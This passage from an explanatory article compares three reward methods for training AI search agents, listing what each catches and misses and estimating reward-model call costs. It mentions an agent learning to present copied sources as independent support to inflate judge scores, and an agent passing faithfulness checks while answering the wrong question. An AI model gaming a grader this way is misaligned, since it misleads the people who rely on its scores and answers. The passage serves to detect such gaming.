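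They also describe a way to catch inflated scores. If all the supporting documents share one origin, an honest answer can't earn a label above 3, so a higher label means either the judge made a mistake or the agent has learned to present copies as independent support.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction reward | A search for the wrong thing | A wrong final response | A general-purpose reconstructor and an embedding model |
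| VERITAS | Reasoning that ignores the search results | Careful reasoning about the wrong person | Gold answers and a judge trained on labels from a larger model |
| CSEG-RM | Missing citations, dependent sources and ignored conflicts | A well-supported answer to a different question | A judge trained on constructed, labelled examples |

The off-target search about the Burj Khalifa shows why these methods can complement each other. The agent looks up the structural engineer, reads the results carefully and reports the population of Fulton, Missouri. It could pass all three faithfulness measures, and with enough good citations it could also pass CSEG-RM's checks, since none of the six tests whether the answer addresses the question. The correct-answer part of VERITAS would catch the mistake, but it needs a gold answer. A reconstructor should guess a question about the engineer, which would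 lower the reward.

A trainer without gold answers could therefore use reconstruction to reward the search and something like CSEG-RM to reward the response. Neither group tested this combination. The main obstacle is the number of calls to the reward model. Zhao and colleagues scored about 100,000 answers during training, which took roughly 300,000 calls, or about three per answer. If An and colleagues' full run has 768,000 attempts, scoring them all at that rate would take about 2.3 million calls in addition to the reconstructions. Scoring a random 2% of attempts would take about 46,000 calls, which wouldn't train the agent but would show whether its responses were getting worse.
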